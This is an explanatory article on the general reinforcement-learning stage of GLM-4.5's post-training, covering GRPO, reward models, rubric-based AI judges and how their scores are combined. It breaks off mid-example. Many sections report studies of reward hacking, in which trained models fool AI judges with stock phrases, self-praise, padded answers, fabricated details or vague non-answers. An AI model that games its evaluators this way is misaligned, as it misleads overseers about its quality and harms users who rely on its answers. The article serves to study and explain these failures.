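# The general reinforcement-learning stage in GLM-4.5's post-training

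## What GLM-4.5 is and how its general reinforcement learning works

GLM-4.5 is a large language model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai. Tsinghua researchers led the founding of Zhipu in 2019, and the company listed its shares at the beginning of 2026, according to The Business Times' *China’s Zhipu unveils new AI model, jolting race with DeepSeek*. The model's weights are open, so anyone can download and run it. General reinforcement learning, or General RL, is the part of its training that targets overall behaviour (how good the answers are, whether they follow instructions, and how often they break down in odd ways) rather than skill at mathematics or programming.

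GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token (a word or a piece of one), according to its technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025). Only some are active because the model uses a mixture-of-experts design. In most layers, a router sends each token through eight of 160 small sub-networks, and every token also passes through one shared sub-network. A smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Both models can write out a chain of reasoning before answering (thinking mode) or answer at once (direct-response mode).

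GLM-5 followed in February 2026. The current model is GLM-5.4, which reached Zhipu's coding subscribers on 23 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

### From base model to assistant

After pre-training on 23 trillion tokens, the model can continue text but is a poor assistant. Post-training addresses this, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Reasoning RL then trains it on mathematics, code and science, where a program can often check the answer, and Agentic RL trains it on long tasks such as searching the web or repairing software. General RL covers overall behaviour. Zhipu's team also trains separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, then merges them by training a single model on their outputs. (Each expert model is a full copy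 of the network, not one of the 160 "experts" inside a layer.) The *GLM-4.5* report describes General RL as the final stage of post-training, but it also puts a general-chat expert before this merge, and it doesn't specify whether each General RL task comes before or after the merge.

General RL consists of four tasks:

- Holistic RL aims at better answers across the whole range of things people ask.
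- Instruction Following RL trains the model to satisfy explicit demands about content and format.
- Function Calling RL trains it to call external software tools correctly.
- Pathology RL penalises rare faults, such as mixing languages or repeating the same text.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. To produce a rollout, the model samples a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until the response or task is complete. A reward is a number that scores the rollout. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable and those of low-scoring rollouts less probable.

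Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning mainly in that nobody has to write the right answer. It only needs a way to recognise a better answer when the policy generates one.

General RL uses rewards from rules, human feedback and AI feedback. Rules are the simplest. A fixed program counts words, or compares a function call with the correct one, and returns a score. For human feedback, annotators cannot read every rollout in a training run, so they compare pairs of responses, and Zhipu's team uses their choices to train a separate reward model that gives a response a numerical score. Training a policy on these rewards is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model evaluates the responses, usually using written criteria.

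The *GLM-4.5* report credits rules with precision, human annotators with nuanced judgment, and AI evaluation with scalability. These claims are plausible, but the report includes no experiment that trains on each source of feedback alone and compares the results.

The feedback sources also have drawbacks, which the report on the successor model, *GLM-5* (2026), discusses more openly. Rules cover only what can be checked deterministically. Reward models give steady scores but are more vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. For example, if a reward model favors long answers, the policy learns to pad. Language models that write out or structure their evaluations are less vulnerable to this, but their scores are noisier.

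Reward hacking is a practical concern. In the last reinforcement-learning stage of its own reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek ran 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400. It limited their use because longer training on them may lead to hacking, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### GRPO step by step

To update the model from these scores, Zhipu's team builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* while training a mathematics model.

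The naive approach raises the probability of each response in proportion to its reward. If four responses to one prompt earn rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, it raises the probability of all four, including the worst, because every reward is positive. The best response gets the largest increase and will eventually dominate, but only after a great many noisy samples.

The cure is to subtract a baseline, a guess at what this prompt usually earns. Subtracting a constant $b$ changes nothing on average, because the probabilities of all possible responses always sum to one:

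$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$. What the baseline does remove is noise.

The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and has to learn alongside it. Shao and colleagues dropped that network. They sample a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, score each one, and use the group's own average as the baseline. (Each response's reward is part of that average, which shrinks the expected update by a factor of $(G-1)/G$ but leaves its direction alone.) They then divide by the group's standard deviation, so that prompts with widely spread scores do not drown out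 the others. The result is the advantage of response $i$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

For the four responses above, the mean is 0.6. The squared deviations are 0.09, 0, 0.01 and 0.04. They average 0.035, and the square root of that is 0.187.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
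| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.53 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.07 |

The update makes A more probable and C and D less probable. B's score is exactly average, so its advantage is zero and it is not reinforced, although it may be a decent answer. In a weaker group, B would have had a positive advantage.

One complication remains. Generating rollouts is expensive, so a training run may take several update steps on one batch, and after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. GRPO therefore tracks, for each token, the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. Token $t$ of response $i$ then contributes

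$$c_{i,t}=\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big),$$

where "clip" holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each response, then over the $G$ responses in the group, and adjusts $\theta$ to make the result as large as possible. The original version also has a penalty term, which comes up below.

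Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token in response A had probability 0.30 when the old policy drew it. If the current policy gives it 0.33, the ratio is 1.1 and the token contributes 1.1 × 1.60 = 1.76. At 0.39 the ratio is 1.3, but the clipped term caps the contribution at 1.2 × 1.60 = 1.92, so raising the probability further adds nothing. For a token in D, once the ratio has dropped below 0.8, the objective no longer rewards lowering its probability. If the token has become more probable instead, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the objective still pushes its probability down without any clipping.

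All the tokens in a response share one advantage. This is crude, because a good paragraph in a bad answer is penalized along with the rest, but these errors should mostly cancel out over many groups.

The *GLM-4.5* report names GRPO but does not give this formula, or the group size and clip range for General RL. For comparison, the reasoning stage of *GLM-5* used groups of 32 and clipped the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28.

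### When every response scores the same

If all four responses earn 1, the mean is 1 and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which strictly makes the advantage 0/0. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, so the group produces no reward-driven update. Four rewards of 0 have the same effect, because GRPO scores each response only relative to the others in its group.

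For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the update from one prompt is exactly the contrast between the correct and incorrect responses, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of $G$ responses are correct. With eight responses, it is 0.5 when half are correct, 0.33 when only one is correct, and zero when all or none are correct. The policy therefore learns most from prompts it gets right about half the time.

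Zhipu's team encountered this in Reasoning RL, where easy problems produced groups of all ones late in training and hard problems produced groups of all zeros early on. The team addressed it by switching to harder problems partway through. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a GRPO variant, addresses this more directly by using only groups that contain both right and wrong answers, which requires generating extra responses to replace the discarded ones. The *GLM-4.5* report also mentions "dynamic sampling" for general-purpose tasks but does not define it.

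Scores from a reward model rarely tie exactly, so they seldom leave a group without signal, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences between them. If four responses score 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, the standard deviation is about 0.007. The top response then gets an advantage of 1.41, nearly as much as response A earned with a lead of 0.3 over the average, even though its own lead of 0.01 may be pure noise. This matters more for General RL than for mathematics, because more of General RL's reward comes from learned scores.

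### The missing KL penalty

Shao and colleagues subtract one more term from the objective, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

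If the policy gives a token probability 0.6 where the reference gave 0.3, the log-ratio is 0.69. With $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty for that token is about 0.028. The penalty is small when the policy stays close to the reference and grows as it drifts away.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a penalty for moving away from the reference model is usually used because a policy that only maximises a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Staying near the reference keeps the policy's responses among those for which the reward model's scores are reliable. The penalty also helps to prevent incoherent text, but it limits how far the policy can improve, a trade-off that *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes.

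The Reasoning RL section of the *GLM-4.5* report describes Zhipu's "overall RL algorithm" as GRPO without the KL penalty. The word "overall" suggests that General RL also omits the penalty, but the General RL section doesn't confirm this, and the report doesn't compare runs with and without it.

*DAPO* had omitted the KL penalty a few months before GLM-4.5 did, and *GLM-5* omits it again in its reasoning stage to "accelerate RL improvement". *DeepSeek-R1* kept the penalty, but it constrained the policy very weakly because its coefficient was only 0.001 and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Practice is still divided. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites recent methods that omit the penalty to allow larger changes to the policy, and other work that finds the penalty helps both performance and stability.

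Omitting the penalty is easier to defend for mathematics than for General RL. If a program checks the final answer, the policy still has to get the answer right, however far it moves from its starting point. But a policy scored by a reward model can, by moving far enough, find responses that the model overrates. Clipping doesn't replace the penalty because it limits movement only relative to the policy that generated the latest rollouts, and hundreds of small permitted steps can add up to a large change. Without the penalty, protection against reward hacking has to come mostly from the rewards themselves, so the mixture of rules, human preferences and AI judges matters more.

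### A printed formula that sums to zero

The one group objective that the *GLM-4.5* report does print is in its section on Agentic RL, and it cannot be right as it stands. For $K$ rollouts $y_1,\dots,y_K$ on a problem $x$, write $d_i$ for the reward of $y_i$ minus the group's mean reward. The objective is then

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{d_1+d_2+\dots+d_K}{K}\right].$$

Deviations from a mean always sum to zero. In the worked example they are 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. The expression is therefore zero for every group and every setting of the parameters. Its gradient is also zero, so training on the expression as written would never change the model.

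The formula lacks the policy. Each deviation has to multiply a term that depends on $\theta$, in the simplest case the log-probability of the response:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{d_1\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)+\dots+d_K\log\pi_\theta(y_K\mid x)}{K}\right].$$

Now the gradient raises the probability of above-average rollouts and lowers the rest. (The full GRPO objective also has the *value* zero at the first update on a batch, when every ratio is 1. Its gradient is not zero, because the ratios change with $\theta$.)

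Two passages support this reading. Directly below the formula, the report states that only tokens the model generated count towards the loss, which makes sense only if the loss contains token probabilities. *GLM-5* reprints the formula unchanged, but shortly afterwards gives a fuller objective for the same kind of agent training, which includes the log-probability.

The repaired version still differs from standard GRPO in that it subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. If Zhipu's team also used it for General RL, near-ties between reward-model scores would produce only small updates, which would largely solve the problem of magnified noise. But the *GLM-4.5* report describes Instruction Following RL only as "GRPO training", which suggests the standard form that includes the division.

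## Training overall response quality with human and AI feedback

Holistic RL, the broadest of the four General RL tasks, covers almost anything a person might type into a chatbot, so no fixed program can score the responses. Zhipu's team instead scores them with a reward model trained on human preferences and with a language model that applies a rubric (a list of written criteria).

The team sorted its small training set of roughly 5,000 prompts into 7 primary, 33 secondary and 139 tertiary categories. *GLM-4.5* describes the set as balanced, but the team does not publish the list of categories or the balancing method. An even split would give about 714 prompts per primary category, 152 per secondary and 36 per tertiary.

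Balance matters because standard GRPO gives prompts similar weight, so a category's influence on the model depends mostly on how many prompts it has. If 30% of real chatbot requests were about code and 0.1% were for wedding speeches, a random sample of 5,000 would have about 1,500 coding prompts and five for wedding speeches, and the policy would learn next to nothing about speeches. Splitting the sample evenly gives each category 36 prompts.

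Thirty-six prompts can still miss many failures, and training can't penalize a failure that never comes up. If a failure occurs on one prompt in 20 within a category, a set of 36 has an 84% chance of including at least one such prompt. If it occurs on one in 100, the chance is only 30%.

However, the policy writes new responses on every pass, so 5,000 prompts provide more training data than they would in supervised fine-tuning. With eight responses per prompt (an assumed figure), one pass produces 40,000 scored responses. That is probably plenty for behaviors that carry over from one prompt to the next, such as answering the question first or admitting uncertainty, but far too little to cover specialist subjects or unusual requests one by one.

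### From human comparisons to a score

Human annotators compare responses on instruction following, safety, factual correctness and other criteria, then give a single label that covers them all. If one response is more accurate and the other follows the requested format, the annotator must decide which matters more. The reward model learns that trade-off from the labels, even though no one has written it down.

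The team doesn't state how it trains the reward model. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in its standard form. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l)=\sigma(r_w-r_l),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

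Training then minimizes the loss $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ over all the labeled pairs, where $r_w$ is the model's score for the response the annotator chose, $y_w$, and $r_l$ is its score for the rejected one. Suppose the model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The size of the correction to the score difference is one minus the probability, so it is about twice as large for the wrongly ordered pair (0.69 against 0.31).

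This loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss, so a poem with a score of 2 isn't necessarily better than a tax answer with a score of 1. GRPO works well with such scores because it subtracts the group's mean, which removes any such offset.

Zhipu had the same problem with an earlier chatbot. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) used PPO, which has no group mean to subtract, so they subtracted the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They removed ties and circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) from their data and trained the reward model on the remaining 221,866 comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

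People tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers, so a reward model can predict their preferences fairly well just by measuring length. To counter this, Hou and colleagues also sorted the pairs of responses into buckets by difference in length, then balanced each bucket so that the longer response won as often as it lost. For example, if the longer response won 700 of 1,000 pairs, keeping 300 wins and 300 losses would make length useless for predicting the winner.

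The results were mixed. The larger reward model, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with held-out human judgments 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That was accurate enough to be useful. Human evaluators preferred the RLHF model on 30% of prompts and the supervised model on 15%, with ties on the rest. However, the larger model's average response still grew from 306 to 380 tokens, while the smaller model's responses became slightly shorter.

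A reward model that is wrong on a third of pairs can still improve a policy, because random errors mostly cancel over thousands of comparisons. Systematic errors don't cancel, and a policy can exploit them.

### Scoring against a rubric

For the AI feedback, Zhipu's team wrote separate rubrics for prompts with an objectively correct answer and prompts without one. An AI judge can check a response about the boiling point of ethanol against a reference answer, but it can only apply general criteria to a birthday poem. The team has published neither the rubrics nor the name of the judge model.

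In a common form of rubric scoring, the judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R=\frac{w_1s_1+\dots+w_ms_m}{w_1+\dots+w_m}.$$

$s_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, a response that fails the most important criterion and meets the other two still scores 0.4.

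Experiments in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) show that reference answers can make a large difference. A 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family learned school mathematics without an answer key, by judging whether its own solutions were correct. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and the judge accepted them.

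Giving the judge the true answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable. Even 1% prevented the collapse, with only a slight loss of accuracy. Holistic RL also mixes prompts with and without reference answers, which ought to help, but in the mathematics experiment the problems with known answers were of the same kind as the rest. Checking chemistry facts against a reference probably does little to stop a policy from learning to write bad poems that the judge scores highly.

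### Combining the two scores

The team merges the human and AI feedback into one reward but doesn't say how. This matters because the merging rule can determine which responses the policy learns from.

In this example, a reward model and an AI judge each score four responses to one prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. Response A is charming but skips one of the user's questions, so the reward model scores it higher than the AI judge does. Response B answers every question but in a flat tone. The table gives the combined reward and the GRPO advantage under two weightings of the scores.

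| Response | Reward model | AI judge | 70% reward model, 30% judge | Advantage | 30% reward model, 70% judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | +1.29 | 0.55 | −0.47 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | +0.60 | 0.74 | +1.64 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.64 | 0.50 | −1.03 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.42 | −1.25 | 0.58 | −0.14 |

With more weight on the reward model, A ranks first and training makes it more probable, but with more weight on the judge, A ranks third among the same responses and training makes it less probable.

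Each score's influence on the total also depends on its scale. If the reward model's raw scores run from −5 to 5 and the judge's from 0 to 1, the reward model's scores will dominate the total when the weights are equal. One remedy, used in *GDPO* (2026), is to normalize each score within the group before adding them up.

GDPO also preserves information that GRPO loses. Suppose each group has two responses, scored with two yes-or-no rewards. In one group, the better response earns one reward and the other earns neither. In a second group, the better response earns both and the other earns neither. The totals are 1 and 0 in the first group and 2 and 0 in the second, but GRPO turns both into advantages of +1 and −1. GDPO normalizes each reward before adding them, which gives ±1 in the first group and ±2 in the second, so earning both rewards counts for more. A final normalization over the whole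 batch keeps that ratio.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that, even after normalization, positively correlated rewards raise each other's covariance with the combined score. If the reward model and the AI judge both favor long answers, length will count for more than either weight suggests.

### Averaging and shared errors

Zhipu's team says that merging human and AI feedback yields "more reliable and expressive reward signals" and makes up for the limitations of each. This is plausible because, when the errors in two scores are unrelated, their average is usually more accurate than either one.

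Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how far this argument goes. If $J$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the error of their mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

Averaging two judges with unrelated errors halves the variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls by only 20%, which makes the typical error about 11% smaller. Ten judges with the same correlation would reduce the variance by 36%, and no number of judges could reduce it by more than 40%, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

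Optimization can easily outrun a gain of this size. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the top-scoring of $K$ responses can overstate its quality. Leaving aside any fixed offset for the prompt, the bound grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$. Choosing from 256 responses instead of 8 therefore raises it by 63%, far more than the 11% that the second judge took off. (GRPO doesn't simply pick the top response, but it also moves the policy towards whatever scores well.)

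The reward model and the AI judge can agree and still both be wrong. If each adds half a point for bullet points, their scores will look the same as if bullet points really made answers half a point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as known facts or a fresh set of human ratings.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because all the models make some of the same mistakes. Combinations worked better when the models differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning. This is a point in favor of Zhipu's design, since a reward model trained on human choices differs considerably from a language model that reads a rubric. Both may still overrate long or tidily formatted responses.

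In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, however, averaging four different AI judges made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse in accuracy. The policy found wording that most of the judges accepted. None of these experiments combined a human-preference model with a rubric judge. So Zhipu's claim is believable for random noise, but there is little reason to trust merging alone to stop reward hacking.

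### Equally accurate reward models with opposite faults

Collecting human judgments at every training step would cost too much, so researchers usually study over-optimization by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They train a smaller proxy model on the gold model's choices, then train the policy on the proxy's scores while tracking the scores from both models.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did this with Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, over 600 training steps. They put both scores on one scale and measured how much of the rise in the proxy score had no matching rise in the gold score. For example, if the proxy score rises by 2 and the gold score by 1, the unmatched share is 50%. The unmatched share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and reward model.

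The gold score leveled off but didn't collapse, which they attribute to the KL penalty that kept the policy near its starting point. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell slightly after its peak. GLM-4.5's reinforcement learning seems to omit the penalty, so it would lack this protection.

Two of the proxies had the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, 79.8%, but the policies trained on them failed in opposite ways. Policies trained on the Qwen-based proxy made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% to 95% before reinforcement learning. Policies trained on the Llama-based proxy left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. An accuracy figure for GLM-4.5's reward model, if there were one, would therefore not show whether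 it tends to favor made-up details or non-answers.

Merging might also work here. One proxy gave higher scores to confident details and the other to displays of diligence, so their average might well have encouraged both faults less strongly. But both proxies scored responses that went along with a user's wrong suggestion about the same as responses that didn't, so averaging can't help with that mistake.

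### Rubrics that reward worse answers

AI feedback can go wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric itself is bad. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. The medical set alone had 12,519 prompts, more than twice as many as the whole Holistic RL set. Some runs used a weak judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to assign rewards, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

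Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

| Training judge | Rejected, medicine | Rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent learning by the end was not real. The judge's most common error was giving credit to a response that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

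A better judge solves much of this problem, but it can't correct flaws in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

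The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something. Listing every way an answer could be wrong, bloated or irrelevant is much harder than listing what it should mention. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their panel also consists of AI models, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance.

How the criteria are combined also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, using a weighted sum of the criteria. The model's score for covering the rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria for getting the main decision right, which were kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that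 case.

With a weighted sum, points for advice about drinking water can make up for a missing instruction to see a doctor. The researchers kept the wording of every criterion but grouped related criteria and gave credit only when an answer met the whole group. This recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length was more a result of the problem than its cause.

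The damage varied by subject. For dialogue and writing, two AI judges without a rubric both preferred the trained model. This is encouraging for Holistic RL, which presumably includes many dialogue and writing prompts, but there is more reason to doubt its training on medical and other high-stakes prompts.

### Judges with planted biases

Real AI judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one bias at a time. They trained a small Qwen model on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had a chosen feature.

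On instruction-following prompts, the policy began to exploit a bonus for certain words at about step 116, one for a certain format at about step 301, and one for self-praise at about step 478. Exploitation started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, perhaps because ordinary training made both the feature and good answers more common.

Hacking could do serious harm. On a test of health questions, training with the ordinary judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. No hacking appeared in two of the eight settings. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely wrote responses with the features that earned the bonus in those settings, so training had little chance to reinforce them.

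*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) supports that explanation with a judge built to accept every mathematics answer that wasn't in a marked box. In one test, a policy began to exploit this loophole at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A policy that hadn't first been pushed towards unboxed answers wrote only five of them in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the loophole. A training run with no visible exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is sound, because the policy may not have found a loophole yet.

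*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests whether the policy is learning to score well with the training judge without improving its responses. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's responses, which takes fairly little compute. The gap between their scores widens if the policy is learning to do this, but stays constant if one judge is merely stricter. Zhipu's team publishes no such comparison for Holistic RL.

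### One weak verifier in a mixed run

Zhipu's team knew from its own work how much damage a bad reward can do. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) covers the company's models for text and images, which the team trained on many subjects at once with a separate verifier for each. In one run, the team had carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics, but not those for miscellaneous questions about one or several images.

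On the single-image questions, the model raised its reward without becoming more accurate. On the multi-image questions, it learned shortcuts that the verifier repeatedly rewarded by mistake. After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped rising and benchmark results in those subjects dropped sharply, even though their verifier worked properly. All the subjects share one set of parameters, so updates that increase a false reward in one subject can undo skills in another.

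The team blames the multi-image verifier for the collapse. That is hard to establish because the same run had two poor verifiers, but whichever was responsible, the problem came from outside science and mathematics. In other pilot experiments, reward hacking appeared only after more than 500 training iterations. When asked to count something, the model answered "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some AI judges gave that answer a high reward.

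The same danger exists in Holistic RL, which covers 139 categories in one training run. Combining human and AI feedback helps only if one source detects the errors that the other misses in the affected category. For its image models, the team responded by using separate checks for each subject, and it recommended testing each check on typical outputs. Holistic RL's two kinds of rubric, one for prompts with a reference answer and one for prompts without, seem coarse by comparison.

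### GLM-5's objectives and reward types

For the next model, the team broke "overall quality" into parts. *GLM-5* sets three objectives for General RL:

- Foundational correctness means avoiding false facts, faulty logic, ignored instructions and clumsy language.
- Emotional intelligence means responding with empathy and insight, in a way that resembles natural human communication.
- Task-specific quality means doing well at particular kinds of work, such as writing, translation and role-playing.

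The team calls correctness a prerequisite for the other objectives, because a polished answer with false facts can mislead people. A plain average wouldn't enforce this. A response with 0.2 for correctness and 1.0 for each of the other objectives averages 0.73, which beats a response with 0.7 on all three. The second response would rank higher under a gate, which counts the other scores only if correctness passes some threshold. The grouped medical criteria use the same idea. The team doesn't state whether it uses a gate or a sum.

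GLM-5 also has three types of reward, with different trade-offs.

| Reward type | How it scores a response | Stated strength | Stated weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based function | A fixed program checks it | Precise and easy to interpret | Covers only what fixed rules can express |
| Outcome reward model | A trained model gives it a number | Low variance and efficient training | More open to reward hacking |
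| Generative reward model | A language model produces a score or a structured evaluation | Harder to hack | Higher variance |

Variance here means how much the score changes for reasons unrelated to quality. A generative reward model may write a different evaluation each time, so the same response might score 0.6 once and 0.8 the next time. In a GRPO group, that difference can be enough to make a below-average response score above average. Averaging the scores from four independent evaluations halves the typical noise but takes four times the compute, and it does not reduce a bias that all four share.

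The team gives no measurements to support the claim that generative reward models are harder to hack, and the experiments above include many cases of policies fooling language-model judges. The claim may still be true, since a judge that has to spell out its reasons may be less influenced by surface features. A fair test would train the same policy on the same prompts with each type of reward model, but none of the studies above did that.

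The team also adds responses written by human experts to serve as "stylistic and qualitative anchors". It had noticed that training only on model-written responses leads to a recognizable machine style, often wordy and formulaic.

GRPO has particular difficulty correcting a flaw that all the responses in a group share, because it compares each response only with others from the same policy. Suppose all eight responses in a group open with the same flattering sentence, and the reward model takes half a point off each one for it. Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels this penalty, so it doesn't train the policy to drop the sentence.

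A human-written response could supply the missing contrast if the team adds it to the group or trains the policy to imitate it. Hou and colleagues at Zhipu had earlier added a small amount of imitation training during RLHF because the model had begun to forget skills such as writing valid JSON (a structured data format). Using the human response only as a reference for the judge would help less, because all eight responses would compare equally badly with it until the policy happened to write one without the flattering sentence. The team doesn't say which of these methods it uses.

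## Training instruction following with rules, a reward model and a critique model

Instruction Following RL trains the model to meet constraints, which are specific demands in a user's request, such as a 100-word limit or a table. Even a well-written answer can fail to meet them.

Zhipu's team sorted constraints into 7 major and 151 minor types, then built a training set of difficult instructions that covers every type. The *GLM-4.5* report names two kinds, content requirements and formatting rules, but doesn't give the full list or the number of instructions.

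Covering many types of constraint probably helps. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 54 types of constraint that a program can check. A larger and more varied set improved results on types absent from training. So did putting up to five or six constraints in one prompt, even though the test prompts had at most three.

The 151 types form 11,325 pairs, so the instructions can cover every type without covering every combination. Some pairs conflict, such as a tight word limit and a demand for six worked examples. Pyatkin and colleagues kept a list of conflicting constraints so that no prompt would combine them. Zhipu's team doesn't state how it handles conflicts or how many constraints it puts in each instruction.

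### One prompt, three checkers

Three checkers score the responses: deterministic rules, a reward model, and a critique model (a language model that looks for faults in a response). One checker wouldn't be enough for a prompt like this invented one: "My neighbor's dog died yesterday. Write her a note of exactly 30 words, in two paragraphs, with a warm tone."

| Constraint | Deterministic rule | Reward model | Critique model |
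|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 words | Yes, by counting | No, it gives only an overall score | Unreliable, since language models often miscount |
| Two paragraphs | Yes, by counting blank lines | No, though tidy layout may raise the score | Usually |
| Warm tone | No | Partly, as one influence on the overall score | Yes, with reasons |

Now suppose the policy writes this:

> Dear neighbor, I am writing with warm regards to acknowledge the recent loss of your dog.
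>
> Please accept this warm note. It contains warm wishes, warmly sent, from your neighbor.

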